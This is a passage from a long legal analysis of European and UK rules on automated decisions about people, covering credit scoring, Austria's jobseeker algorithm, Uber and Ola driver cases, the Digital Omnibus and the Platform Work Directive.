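The Nuremberg court is right that an agency cannot see how its clients make decisions. But the agency could use its contracts to require clients to report how they use the scores, and a rejected borrower has no such power. For this reason, the Bayreuth court's presumption seems the better rule for small online loans. Without it, the borrower must prove something that only the lender knows before the agency has to explain anything, which partly reopens the gap that the CJEU tried to close.

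Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also took the strict view in June 2026, in a case where a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. A poor score could lead the company's system to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this gave the man a right to an explanation, because the score was a decisive factor in how the company dealt with its customers generally. The agency objected that on this view it would be liable whenever it might have contributed "somehow, somewhere, sometime" to a decision.

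The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set the ruling aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about this man, and the mere possibility of one was not enough. That limit is sensible where nobody turned the person down, but it is harder on people who were turned down and never learned why.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice may be moving the same way. According to ad-hocnews (2026), its judges leaned towards granting a comprehensive right to information only where there is automated decision-making, which a calculated score does not necessarily involve. They heard the case on 18 June 2026 and scheduled their ruling for 21 October.

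### One score, several clients

If a score becomes a decision only when a client relies on it, the same score can be a decision at one bank and not at another. For example, a score of 86 would be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below 90, but not at a bank that reads the applicant's payslips and lends anyway.

In the Bayreuth case, SCHUFA had answered enquiries about the woman from many companies, including a newspaper publisher that kept supplying her with news under an existing contract. The court left out the publisher's enquiry and ordered an explanation for 19 others, all made between December 2022 and October 2023. The judges remarked that SCHUFA can calculate scores as it likes until it sends a particular score to a particular client and that score considerably affects the client's decision.

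Genicot welcomes the SCHUFA ruling overall but thinks this dependence on later use is difficult to apply. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about automated decision-making at an early stage, when an agency does not yet know whether a client will rely on the score. Employers, landlords and insurers, as well as lenders, may look at credit scores.

One solution would be to treat every score from a credit agency as a decision. Genicot mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model because it requires agencies to disclose a person's score for a reasonable fee, however the score is used, and to describe the main factors that lowered it. That works well for disclosure, but Article 22 is also a prohibition, so the same approach in Europe would restrict scores that nobody relies on.

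The Court of Justice may get another chance to clarify this question. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a new request for a preliminary ruling on automated credit checks under Article 22.

### Jobseekers in Austria

The test's clearest application outside credit concerns Austria's public employment service, the AMS. From 2016 the AMS developed a system called AMAS, which estimates how likely a jobseeker is to work a certain number of days within a certain period. AMAS uses ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties and the regional labour market. It leaves out motivation, debts, addiction and housing. The estimate determines whether jobseekers are grouped as having high, medium or low prospects, and an adviser starts from that grouping when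 planning support with them.

The AMS wanted to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS found a proper legal basis. The AMS replied that its guidelines left the final decision to the adviser, and the Federal Administrative Court agreed in December 2020.

The authority appealed. The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and sent the case back two weeks later (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It held that an estimate can be an automated decision even if an adviser has the final say, because the lender also had the final say in the SCHUFA case. The AMAS estimate is an automated decision if it largely determines which group a jobseeker is put in and this significantly affects the person. The lower court had found that training and instructions kept advisers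 from adopting the estimate unquestioningly. The higher court said this showed only that the grouping did not rest on AMAS alone, and that AMAS could still be decisive.

This ruling extended the test to scores produced and used within a single organisation. The SCHUFA judgment concerned three parties, and part of its reasoning was that the bank did not know the agency's formula. At the AMS, one organisation designed and ran the system and employed the advisers, so it had access to all the information. The Austrian judges applied the test anyway, because separating the calculation from the decision it influences, possibly only as a formality, does not take the calculation outside Article 22. On that reasoning, the hiring company's score could be a decision even if its own staff wrote the software.

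The lower court now had to find out which other factors advisers consider and how much weight they give them. On 1 September 2025 it again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the algorithm.

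People's power to override a score is weak evidence of how often they do so, and the Supreme Administrative Court asked about the score's actual influence. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS gained nothing from winning because it had already deleted the data and abandoned the project.

### Can a credit agency score people lawfully?

A credit agency whose score counts as a decision needs one of Article 22's three exceptions, and each of them is awkward for it.

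LG Bayreuth refused to apply the contract exception, because the borrower had no contract with SCHUFA. Boardman and Lölfing think an agency could still argue that the score is necessary for the contract between the borrower and the lender. They have more doubts about consent. Someone who refuses to be scored will probably not get the loan, so their consent is hardly free.

The remaining option is a national law that authorises scoring and contains safeguards. Germany's provision on credit scores regulates their use but not their creation. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Bayreuth court held that it does not authorise anything.

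The German government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act in February 2024 to fix this. The draft would have permitted scoring under the exception for national law and given people a right to information from the companies that create the scores. Parliament's term ended before it voted. Blasek (2025) argues that such a law also has a transparency problem, because people cannot use the required safeguards effectively if they cannot tell how the score was produced.

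In Austria, a consumer applied online for a contract with an energy supplier, which used a score from the agency KSV1870. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in 2025 the data protection authority prohibited the agency from calculating and passing on scores about this person for automated decisions without consent. In the same decision, the authority dismissed the Article 22 complaint against the supplier (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

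So the obligations, including human intervention where Article 22 requires it, fell on the company that calculated the score, not the one that used it. The Bayreuth court noted that SCHUFA lets people correct the data behind a score but has no procedure for a person to intervene in the calculation. If it had one, a reviewer could decide that a disputed invoice should not count and raise somebody's score from 86 to 91, but could not grant the loan and might not know what score the lender wants. The borrower would have to apply again.

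## How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule?

SCHUFA calculated scores and banks used them, but many organisations score people with their own software and have their own staff act on the result. Disputes in these cases are usually about whether the employee at the end of the process did enough for the decision to count as a human one.

Article 22 does not apply at all if an employee was sufficiently involved in the decision. Otherwise, the decision was unlawful from the start unless an exception covered it. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to put somebody at the end of the process, but a weaker one to make sure that this person reviews the decisions.

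### A token step does not count

Read literally, the word "solely" would make the rule very easy to avoid, because the hiring company could pay someone to click "confirm" on each of the 900 rejections.

The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the results, the decisions are still solely automated. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

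A reviewer may have more authority to decide one way than the other. Suppose a recruiter can reject an applicant alone but needs a manager's signature to keep one whom the software marked down. The recruiter can formally change any result, but keeping an applicant takes effort and an awkward conversation, while rejecting one takes a single click.

The recruiters who confirmed all 200 recommendations against applicants with foreign qualifications had the power to overturn the software. The likely problem was competence, because they may not have known when the software was wrong.

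A reviewer who sees only the software's output can't meet the requirement to consider all the relevant data. In the regulators' example of a decision outside the rule, a person reviews an automated recommendation and takes other factors into account. A recruiter who sees only a score of "41 out of 100" has no other factors to consider. A recruiter who reads only a summary written by the scoring software isn't much better off, because the summary probably omits whatever the software overlooked.

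The guidelines don't set a minimum time, but the requirement to consider all the data implies one. A recruiter who confirms 900 rejections in three hours has 12 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read an application.

"Actual influence" is harder to establish. A reviewer who never changes a result may be approving results without checking them, or may be checking software that is nearly always right. If the software makes one clear mistake in every 200 cases, a perfect reviewer who checks 100 cases would find nothing to correct about 61% of the time. If it makes one mistake in 20, the same reviewer would find nothing less than 1% of the time. An unbroken run of confirmations is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisation knows how often its software is wrong. It could estimate that rate by having a sample re-read without the scores, as with the applicants who qualified abroad.

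Under the guidelines, the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data should also record how much humans are involved in a decision and at which stage. A regulator can check this record, although an organisation usually writes the assessment before it knows what its reviewers will do.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud in its drivers' activity. If it finds them, Uber may permanently close the driver's account, which the company calls deactivation. Drivers from the UK and Portugal who had lost their accounts this way sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, arguing that an algorithm had dismissed them.

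Uber replied that its software only produced the signals. Specialists on a risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated them, and at least two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation and held that the deactivations were not solely automated. Software alone had temporarily locked a driver out of the app, but the court thought a lock with no lasting effect was not significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

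On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the deactivations. It held that the employees' part was little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions, and in October 2023 the district court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for not complying properly.

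The two courts considered much the same procedure. The district court accepted a description of the procedure as one in which people decide, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that those people had done something the software could not. The Court of Appeal's approach is closer to the regulators' guidelines, under which the test is whether people actually influence the decision.

The rule that two employees must agree is a stronger safeguard when they work separately. Suppose each employee would wrongly accept half of all false fraud signals. If they judged independently, both would accept only a quarter of them. But if the second employee sees the same signal and knows that a colleague has already accepted it, the two will probably accept more than a quarter. In the worst case, the second employee always agrees, and they accept half, the same as one employee alone.

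Talking to the driver matters because a fraud signal often has an innocent explanation that is not in the data. A driver who cancels an unusual number of trips may be gaming the app, or may work outside a nightclub where passengers wander off. In the GDPR's text, the right to put one's point of view is a safeguard after a lawful automated decision, but the Court of Appeal used the absence of a conversation as evidence on the earlier question of whether the decision was automated at all. This seems reasonable for fraud, where the driver may know the most relevant facts. Requiring an interview for every decision would be excessive, since a loan officer can weigh payslips and bank statements without one.

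In this case, Uber had to supply the evidence of human involvement, since it employed the reviewers and could have described what they did for each decision. German courts have disagreed about whether a borrower must prove that a bank relied on a score, partly because a credit agency, unlike Uber, does not know how its clients decide.

### Steps with nobody in them

The Court of Appeal ruled on two related cases the same day. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in the UK, had asked what data the companies held about them and how software used it.

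| Step | What staff did | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber closes an account after a fraud signal | At least two employees had to agree | Human decision | Automated decision |
| Uber matches drivers with passengers | Nothing | Automated, but without a significant effect | Automated decision |
| Ola deducts pay for trips it considers invalid | Nothing | Automated decision | Automated decision |
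| Ola gives drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles | No decisive part in the scoring | Drivers may see data, but no automated decision | Ola must explain their use in automated decisions |

Where people took no part in a step, the companies had to dispute something other than "solely". For matching, they disputed the size of the effect. Uber's software groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and pairs them up, and any one pairing matters very little. The district court found that the effect on drivers was not significant. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the software determines what work drivers get and so what they earn.

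The small effects add up. If the software gives a driver 5% fewer trips than an otherwise identical colleague who makes 3,000 trips a year at €10 each, the driver earns €1,500 less a year. No single pairing of driver and trip would justify a complaint, so a court that examined the pairings one at a time would never find a significant decision.

Ola's deductions were the simplest step in any of the three cases. The software marked a trip as invalid and took money from the driver without anyone checking. Both courts treated this as an automated decision.

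Ola's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles are intermediate outputs, like a credit score. Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Appeal required Ola to explain how it used them in automated decisions, including the allocation of work. Ola's case was easier in one respect, because the score went straight into other software and the court had no bank employee's judgement to assess.

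The court also ordered the companies to disclose internal driver profiles and the tags attached to them. This disclosure duty applies regardless of human involvement, because the GDPR gives everyone access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. A driver can see a tag such as "suspected fraud" even if an employee typed it in, but has a right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision only if software made it.

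The court rejected both companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding the explanations altogether. EU lawmakers have since written separate rules for such companies in the Platform Work Directive, which also covers software that only supports a decision.

### The UK defines the test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The ICO's older public guide, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, took "solely" almost literally, stating that "there must be no human involvement in the decision-making process". On that reading, even a rubber stamp would take a decision outside the rule, although the ICO asked for active involvement in its more detailed guidance.

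The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025 and replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The test in Article 22A is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The words "in the taking of the decision" exclude some people who greatly influenced the outcome. The manager who set the hiring company's cut-off at 60 influenced every rejection but took no part in rejecting applicant number 437. The same is true of the engineer who chose the software's training data. Under the ICO's approach, which examines each candidate separately, neither person's choice counts as human involvement in a rejection.

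The Act does not define "meaningful", but it sets one compulsory factor. Anyone assessing the human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

Suppose two recruiters each shortlist 10 of 100 applicants. One reads the applications, phones some former employers, and looks at the profiling scores to see whether they missed anything. The other sorts the list by score and reads the top 15 applications. Both have the authority to pick anyone, and both read some applications, but profiling contributes far more to the second shortlist because the scores alone ruled out the 85 applicants the second recruiter never reached.

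This factor resembles the "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA judgment, which does not bind UK courts because it came after Brexit. Both depend on how much weight the score carried. Under the European Court's test, heavy reliance turns the score into a decision by whoever calculated it, whereas under the UK provision it is a reason to call the employer's own decision automated. A vendor that only sells the scores therefore seems less exposed in the UK, and a rejected applicant would have to pursue the employer, who may not know how the vendor's software works.

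The UK provision sets no threshold for human involvement. It doesn't specify whether a decision based 70% on a score and 30% on a recruiter's judgment is automated, and probably no one could measure those percentages. The Act also lets the government specify, in regulations that Parliament must approve, that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to make the test clearer or to declare a very limited form of review sufficient.

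Failing the test now has milder consequences in the UK. Under the old Article 22, an organisation needed one of three exceptions before software could make significant decisions alone. Now most of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for using personal data are enough, including an organisation's legitimate interests. The main limits are that decisions using sensitive data must still meet stricter conditions, and that "recognised legitimate interests", a short list of government-approved purposes, cannot justify solely automated decisions.

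In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In the UK, the definition of "solely" used to separate lawful processes from mostly unlawful ones, but it now mainly determines who gets these safeguards. An employer that wrongly believes its process involves enough human judgement will not offer them.

The hiring company would need someone to consider all 900 low scorers properly to satisfy the ICO that its software only supports recruiters. Or it could admit that software rejects them, tell them so, and review the applications of those who ask.

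### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so it would not change how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. It would make it easier for a company to let software decide alone, mainly by loosening the contract exception.

That exception applies when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. The regulators' example is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. An automated shortlist may be necessary there because finding suitable candidates could be impractical without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. At five minutes each, 30,000 applications would take one person 2,500 hours, well over a year's work.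 The hiring company's 1,000 applications would take about two weeks, so its argument that automation is necessary is much weaker.

The Commission wanted to remove the comparison with a human decision-maker. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, reproduces the Commission's wording, under which the exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under this wording, the time a person would need to read 1,000 applications would no longer matter.

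Cyprus, which was then chairing the Council's negotiations, deleted this change and its explanatory recital in the same draft. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and urged governments not to reopen the article. In April the presidency put back a softer amendment, the one that keeps the prohibition and confines the loosening to Recital 38. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, it did so because several delegations had demanded it.

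Recital 38 is weaker than the Commission's version, but perhaps not by much. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. A company that automates its rejections could cite Recital 38 against the 2018 guidelines. The recital's duty to pick the least intrusive automated method would not help applicants much, because a human reader is not an automated method. The company would only have to compare one piece of software with another.

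The May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept this approach and opened the recital by restating the right. The governments were due to agree a common position in late June, but the item came off the agenda after eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time. This account comes from *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from AAVIT, a Czech industry association that had campaigned for the delay. Businesses disliked the drafts for the opposite reason to EDRi. BSA, a software industry group, complained that the Cypriot texts deleted key proposals for simplifying the GDPR.

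### The October position and the Parliament

Published accounts of the position that the governments finally agreed in October 2026, under an Irish presidency, concentrate on other changes. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, covers pseudonymised data, access requests, data breaches and cookies, and does not mention automated decisions. SCL's summary and The Brussels Times' news report, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, do not mention them either.

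This suggests that the governments did not return to the Commission's version of Article 22, which would have been a conspicuous change. But summaries are poor evidence of what a recital contains, and another part of the package shows that deleted provisions can return. In April the presidency dropped a proposed article on using personal data to develop and operate AI, reasoning that it added nothing to existing law. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a protest by the Austrian privacy group, the October text again contains such an article, now numbered 88bis. It is safest to assume that the Council still has the spring compromise on Article 22, which keeps the right intact and confines any loosening to the recital.

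noyb objects that the new AI article would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens in the context of AI. Even if that is correct, it should not let software reject job applicants without human involvement. A legal ground for using data and an exception under Article 22 are separate requirements. The hiring company might find it easier to justify training its software on old applications, but would still need one of the exceptions before the software could decide alone.

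The European Parliament still had no position in November. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards loosening the EU's digital rules. Centre-left members have wanted to keep the current law, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals, so the result is hard to predict. Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders hope to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027.

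### Would a looser exception be worse for applicants?

Critics of the Commission's proposal assume that it would lead to more automated decisions and less human review. Liberties, a civil liberties network, warns that governments could automate welfare decisions more intensively, and points to the scandal over Dutch welfare payments. The contract exception has little bearing on welfare decisions, because a welfare office normally relies on legislation instead of a contract with the claimant, so the concern applies better to private companies.

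For hiring, the effect depends on what companies do now. The hiring company could handle its 900 low scorers in three ways:

| Approach | Staff time | What a rejected applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every application for five minutes | 75 hours | A human decision |
| A person confirms each rejection in 12 seconds | 3 hours | Nothing, unless a court sees through it |
| Software rejects everyone, and a person reads the 20 applications whose authors object | 1 hour 40 minutes | Notice and a review on request |

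If companies mostly follow the first approach, a looser exception would hurt applicants, because companies could switch to the third and stop reading applications. If companies mostly follow the second, applicants would gain something, because a company could admit that software decides and would then owe them safeguards. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that the second approach, or something like it, is common at least in the UK, although 37 employers is a small sample and the ICO did not choose it to be representative.

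The argument for keeping the strict rule is that the third approach helps only people who object, and most of the 900 will not. The strict rule also gives a regulator something to enforce against the second approach. After losing the first time, the Uber drivers needed two years of appeals to establish that the review in Kraków was symbolic. Few rejected job applicants would go that far over one job.

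## What counts as a decision in platform work?

Uber's drivers had to argue for two years that the staff in Kraków had not made the decisions, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies only where software decides alone. The EU's later *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers software that companies use to "take or support" decisions about people who work through their apps. A courier who wants an explanation therefore doesn't have to show that nobody at the company was involved.

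The Directive applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work on request through a website or app. Food delivery and taxi services are familiar examples, and Human Rights Watch (2026) adds cleaning, care work and translation. Most of the rules on software protect self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because platforms usually treat their couriers as self-employed.

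### The definition and the word it leaves open

Article 2 of the Directive defines an automated decision-making system as one that takes or supports decisions that "significantly affect" people doing platform work. The article lists subjects that such decisions may concern: recruitment, work assignments, earnings, safety and health, working time, training, promotion, and contractual status, including the restriction or closure of an account. The words "in particular" introduce the list, so a decision about something else could also qualify.

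None of the Directive's articles defines "decision". Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, notes that the Directive also sets no threshold for "significantly", and suggests using the subjects it lists as a point of reference.

It is still unclear whether every decision on a listed subject is significant, or whether the list only shows where significant decisions tend to occur and a court must still weigh each one. The list includes "the pricing of individual assignments", and the price of one delivery is a few euros, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude small decisions. The definition probably describes systems rather than single decisions. Software that prices 3,000 deliveries a year for a courier affects that courier's income significantly even if no single price does, and it is then a decision-making system for every price it sets.

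Wray quotes Recital 49 of the preamble, under which "decision" includes "a decision, the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". The definition is circular, but it settles some points that caused trouble under the GDPR. Small decisions can count together, so a court needn't examine the pairings of drivers and passengers one at a time. A platform's silence can also count, as in Wray's example of shadow-banning, where a platform stops offering somebody work without closing the account.

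### One order, one ranking and one rating

Suppose a delivery platform has 300 couriers in a city. Its software offers one of them an order that pays €4.80 for a three-kilometre trip. Every morning it ranks all 300 by how fast they were the day before and how many offers they accepted. It also gives each courier a rating out of 100, and couriers with higher ratings can book next week's shifts earlier.

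| Listed subject | The order | The daily ranking | The rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | No | No | No |
| Work assignments | Yes | If it affects who gets offers | Yes |
| Earnings | Yes, through the price | If bonuses depend on it | Yes, through the hours |
| Safety and health | If the route is dangerous | If it rewards speeding | If refusing a dangerous trip lowers it |
| Working time | Hardly | If it affects shifts | Yes |
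| Training | No | If it selects people for courses | If it selects people for courses |
| Promotion | No | If top places bring a higher status | If a high rating brings a higher status |
| Account | No | If the lowest places lead to suspension | If a low rating leads to suspension |

The order is the smallest of these events, but it fits the list easily because it is an assignment with a price. Article 11 of the Directive gives people a right to an explanation of "any decision taken or supported by" an automated decision-making system, and it does not use the word "significantly". Read literally, the article lets the courier ask why this order paid €4.80.

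A platform would reply that Article 11 covers only significant decisions, because those are the decisions the definition describes. It could cite the Commission, which on 2 December 2026 described the right as access to human review of "significant decisions", according to The Brussels Times. But a press statement is a summary, and the drafting history supports the courier. The Commission's 2021 proposal limited explanations to decisions that significantly affected working conditions, and the final text dropped that limit. The negotiators may have thought that the definition already imposed it, so the point is open until a court decides it.

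A literal reading would have some strange results. Offering an order to one courier means not offering it to the others, and under Recital 49 the lack of a decision counts as a decision. If 20 couriers are waiting and 40 orders arrive in an hour, the software passes over a courier 760 times. Couriers would rarely ask about one of those. They are more likely to ask why they got eight orders on Friday evening instead of the usual fifteen, and the words "a set of decisions" allow that question.

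The ranking is harder to classify because it may not decide anything by itself. If the platform only displays it in the app, it is probably the output of an automated monitoring system, a separate category that covers electronic evaluation of people's work. The platform must then tell couriers what data it uses and why, but the right to an explanation in Article 11 does not apply.

That changes if the software offers orders to high-ranked couriers first, because the ranking is then part of a system that supports decisions about assignments. Whether the ranking is also a decision matters much less than it did for OQ's credit score, since it is enough that software helped to make a decision later in the chain. OQ could get the reasons only by establishing that the score was itself a decision. The courier can ask about the eight orders on Friday, and a truthful answer has to include their rank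 of 212th and how it came about.

### How Foodinho's score became shifts and orders

Before the Directive existed, regulators had already examined a rating that controlled shifts. In a decision of 10 June 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery app Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because of what the company called its excellence system.

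The system's software combined feedback from customers and restaurants with other data, such as how many orders a courier had delivered and whether they had worked at busy times, to give each courier a score. Couriers with high scores could book shifts first, and the others chose from whatever was left. The software also assigned orders during shifts. Couriers without a shift got no orders, so negative feedback from a few customers could lead to a courier losing a week's work, although nobody at the company had decided to reduce it.

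The Garante applied Article 22 of the GDPR. It found that the score significantly affected couriers because it could give or deny them access to work at particular times. It also found that Foodinho had not provided the safeguards the article requires, such as human intervention, and told the company to prevent discriminatory use of the feedback.

In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million, in a case concerning the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The authority had opened its inquiry after a courier died on a delivery in Florence in 2022 and the platform sent a message closing his account. It again objected to the score that gave couriers priority in booking shifts and to the automated assignment of orders within a shift, because both still lacked the safeguards. The GDPR clearly covered the score, but the company had still not provided the required human review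 three years after an earlier large fine.

The Directive would cover each step of Foodinho's process whether or not software acted alone, but that doesn't settle how much protection the courier would get at each step.

### What a courier can demand

Articles 9 to 11 contain several protections, and they apply to different sets of decisions.

| Protection | Decisions it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
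| General information about the systems | All categories of decision that affect people "in any manner" | First working day, before relevant changes, and on request |
| Evaluation of the systems' effects | Decisions that monitoring or decision-making systems take or support | At least every two years |
| Explanation, with a contact person | Any decision that a decision-making system takes or supports | Without undue delay |
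| Written reasons | Restriction, suspension or closure of an account, refusal of pay, contractual status, similar effects, and other essential aspects of the contract | The day the decision takes effect |
| Review on request | Any decision that a decision-making system takes or supports | Written reply within two weeks of the request |
| Correction, or else compensation | Decisions that infringe the person's rights | Correction within two weeks of the decision |
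| Decision by a human being | Restriction, suspension or ending of an account or contract, and anything equally harmful | Applies from the start |

For the €4.80 order, the courier can get an explanation and a review. If the contract rate is €1.60 per kilometre and the software measured three kilometres on a five-kilometre route, the platform has infringed a contractual right and owes another €3.20. If the courier's complaint is just that a colleague got a better order, they may receive only an explanation. Correction requires an infringement of rights, and a bad or unfair allocation of orders doesn't necessarily infringe any.

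A platform has two weeks to answer a request for review, but any correction is due within two weeks of the decision itself. If a courier asks for a review ten days after the decision, the reply may come on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correction. This matters little for a delivered order, where only compensation is left, but a great deal for a suspended account. National laws would do better to count both periods from the request.

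The article is called "Human review", but its text does not state that a human must carry out the review. The contact person must have the competence, training and authority to discuss and clarify the reasons for the decision. Only the staff who oversee the systems under Article 10 must have authority to override automated decisions. On the wording alone, a platform could therefore appoint a contact person who cannot change the decision, and send a written reply that software drafted. The article's title and purpose count against this reading, and a court would probably not accept it.

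### Does a bad rating count as a suspension?

Article 10(5) contains the strongest protection. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, "or any other decision of equivalent detriment". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

It is unclear whether lowering a courier's rating counts as a decision that a human must take. Suppose a courier normally books 30 hours a week at about €10 an hour. After their rating falls, they have to book later, when only six hours are left, so they lose 24 hours and €240 a week. A two-day suspension would lose the same courier about 12 hours, or €120. Measured by lost pay, the lower rating does twice as much harm every week as the suspension does in total, but only the suspension clearly requires a human decision.

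The argument against counting lost hours as a decision is that all the named decisions concern a person's status on the platform, while the courier with six hours still has an open account and can recover. If every serious loss of work counted, somebody would have to approve the weekly schedule of every courier with a poor rating. In the worst cases, though, the rule is meant to require that approval. A rating so low that a courier can book nothing for a month has the same effect as a suspension, and it seems right to treat it as one. The text gives no figure for cases between that and the loss of a few hours, and national courts may well draw the line in different places.

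Refusing to pay somebody is not among the decisions listed in Article 10(5), although it does require written reasons. So software may apparently deduct pay for trips it classifies as invalid, as Ola's did, if the platform gives written reasons that day and reviews the deduction on request. A driver could argue that a large deduction is as harmful as the listed decisions, but a €5 deduction probably isn't.

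Article 10(5) also has no equivalent of the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement. It concerns who takes the decision and not what that person relies on, so it is narrower than Privacy International's summary of the final text, which says that platforms cannot fire or suspend people "based on a decision made by an algorithm". Article 11 requires written reasons for account closures that a system supported, so the lawmakers expected software to recommend them. An employee who confirms each recommendation in 12 seconds has, in a literal sense, taken the decision. Courts could apply the GDPR's standard, with the Amsterdam ruling on Uber as a good model, but drivers may have to go to court again to establish this.

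### Who and what falls outside the rights

The Directive's definition lists recruitment first, but a rejected applicant seems to have no right to an explanation or review under the Directive. Article 11 gives those rights to a "person performing platform work", and a rejected applicant has not performed any. Other provisions expressly cover applicants, limiting the use of sensitive personal data from the start of recruitment and requiring that applicants receive information about the systems before the procedure begins. Articles 10 and 11 contain no similar extension, so the applicant has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only if software made the decision alone.

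Article 11 also excludes "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces, roughly traders who offer goods or services to consumers through an intermediary. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through such a site may be one. The 2019 regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. Article 10 still applies to business users, so only a human can decide to close the cleaner's account.

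A third group has the rights but may find them awkward to use. Many couriers have a contract with a subcontractor, while the platform has the system and the data. Wray describes such a courier who wants a review. The situation is close to the gap between SCHUFA and the bank, but the Directive requires member states to give these workers the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform. Wray concludes that the two companies must cooperate so that asking for a review through a subcontractor is no harder than asking the platform directly.

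Every two years, whether or not anyone has complained, a platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect people, including whether they treat people equally. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change or stop the system. Because the evaluation covers the whole system, it can reveal patterns that no courier sees in their own case. Workers' representatives take part, but Wray notes that this excludes representatives of self-employed couriers.

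Nobody can evaluate every decision. According to Wray, an expert group convened by the Commission suggested representative sampling and described the accompanying oversight as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people watch the system and step in when necessary. But if a platform's software makes two million decisions a year and 200 of them are refusals of pay, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one refusal. The platform would need to sample refusals separately to learn much about them.

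### What changed between the proposal and the law

The European Commission published its proposal on 9 December 2021. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)762* (2021) treats algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work, as inherent to how platforms do business. The proposal's definition already covered systems that "take or support" decisions, and it later changed less than the rights around it.

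| | Proposal, 2021 | Directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Named subjects | Assignments, earnings, safety, hours, promotion, contractual status | Also recruitment, training and the pricing of individual assignments |
| Explanation and review | Decisions that significantly affect working conditions | Any decision that a decision-making system takes or supports |
| Closing an account | No rule that a human must decide | A human must decide |
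| Reply to a request for review | One week, or up to two for smaller companies | Two weeks |
| Evaluation | Regularly | At least every two years, with workers' representatives |

Most of the changes help workers. The European Parliament's December 2022 report called for stronger human oversight, and the rule on account closures is the clearest result. The slower reply helps platforms, but two weeks is a long time for a courier with a suspended account and rent to pay.

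Neither text defines "decision" in its articles. Recital 49 partly defines it, but a member state that copies only the articles into its law will leave that definition out.

### Italy's version

The draft decree that the Italian government sent to parliament in July 2026, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), copies the Directive's definition of automated decision-making systems almost word for word, with the same eight subjects. Its list of definitions does not include "decision".

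The final text, Legislative Decree 208 of 2 November 2026, took effect on 2 December. According to Diario FVG's *Lavoro tramite piattaforme, dal 2 dicembre nuove tutele anche in FVG* (2026), a person can ask for an explanation when a decision that an automated system made or supported affects their contract or working conditions. This partly answers the question about the €4.80 order, because the effect need not be significant. An underpaid order should qualify, but a ranking that the platform only displays probably would not.

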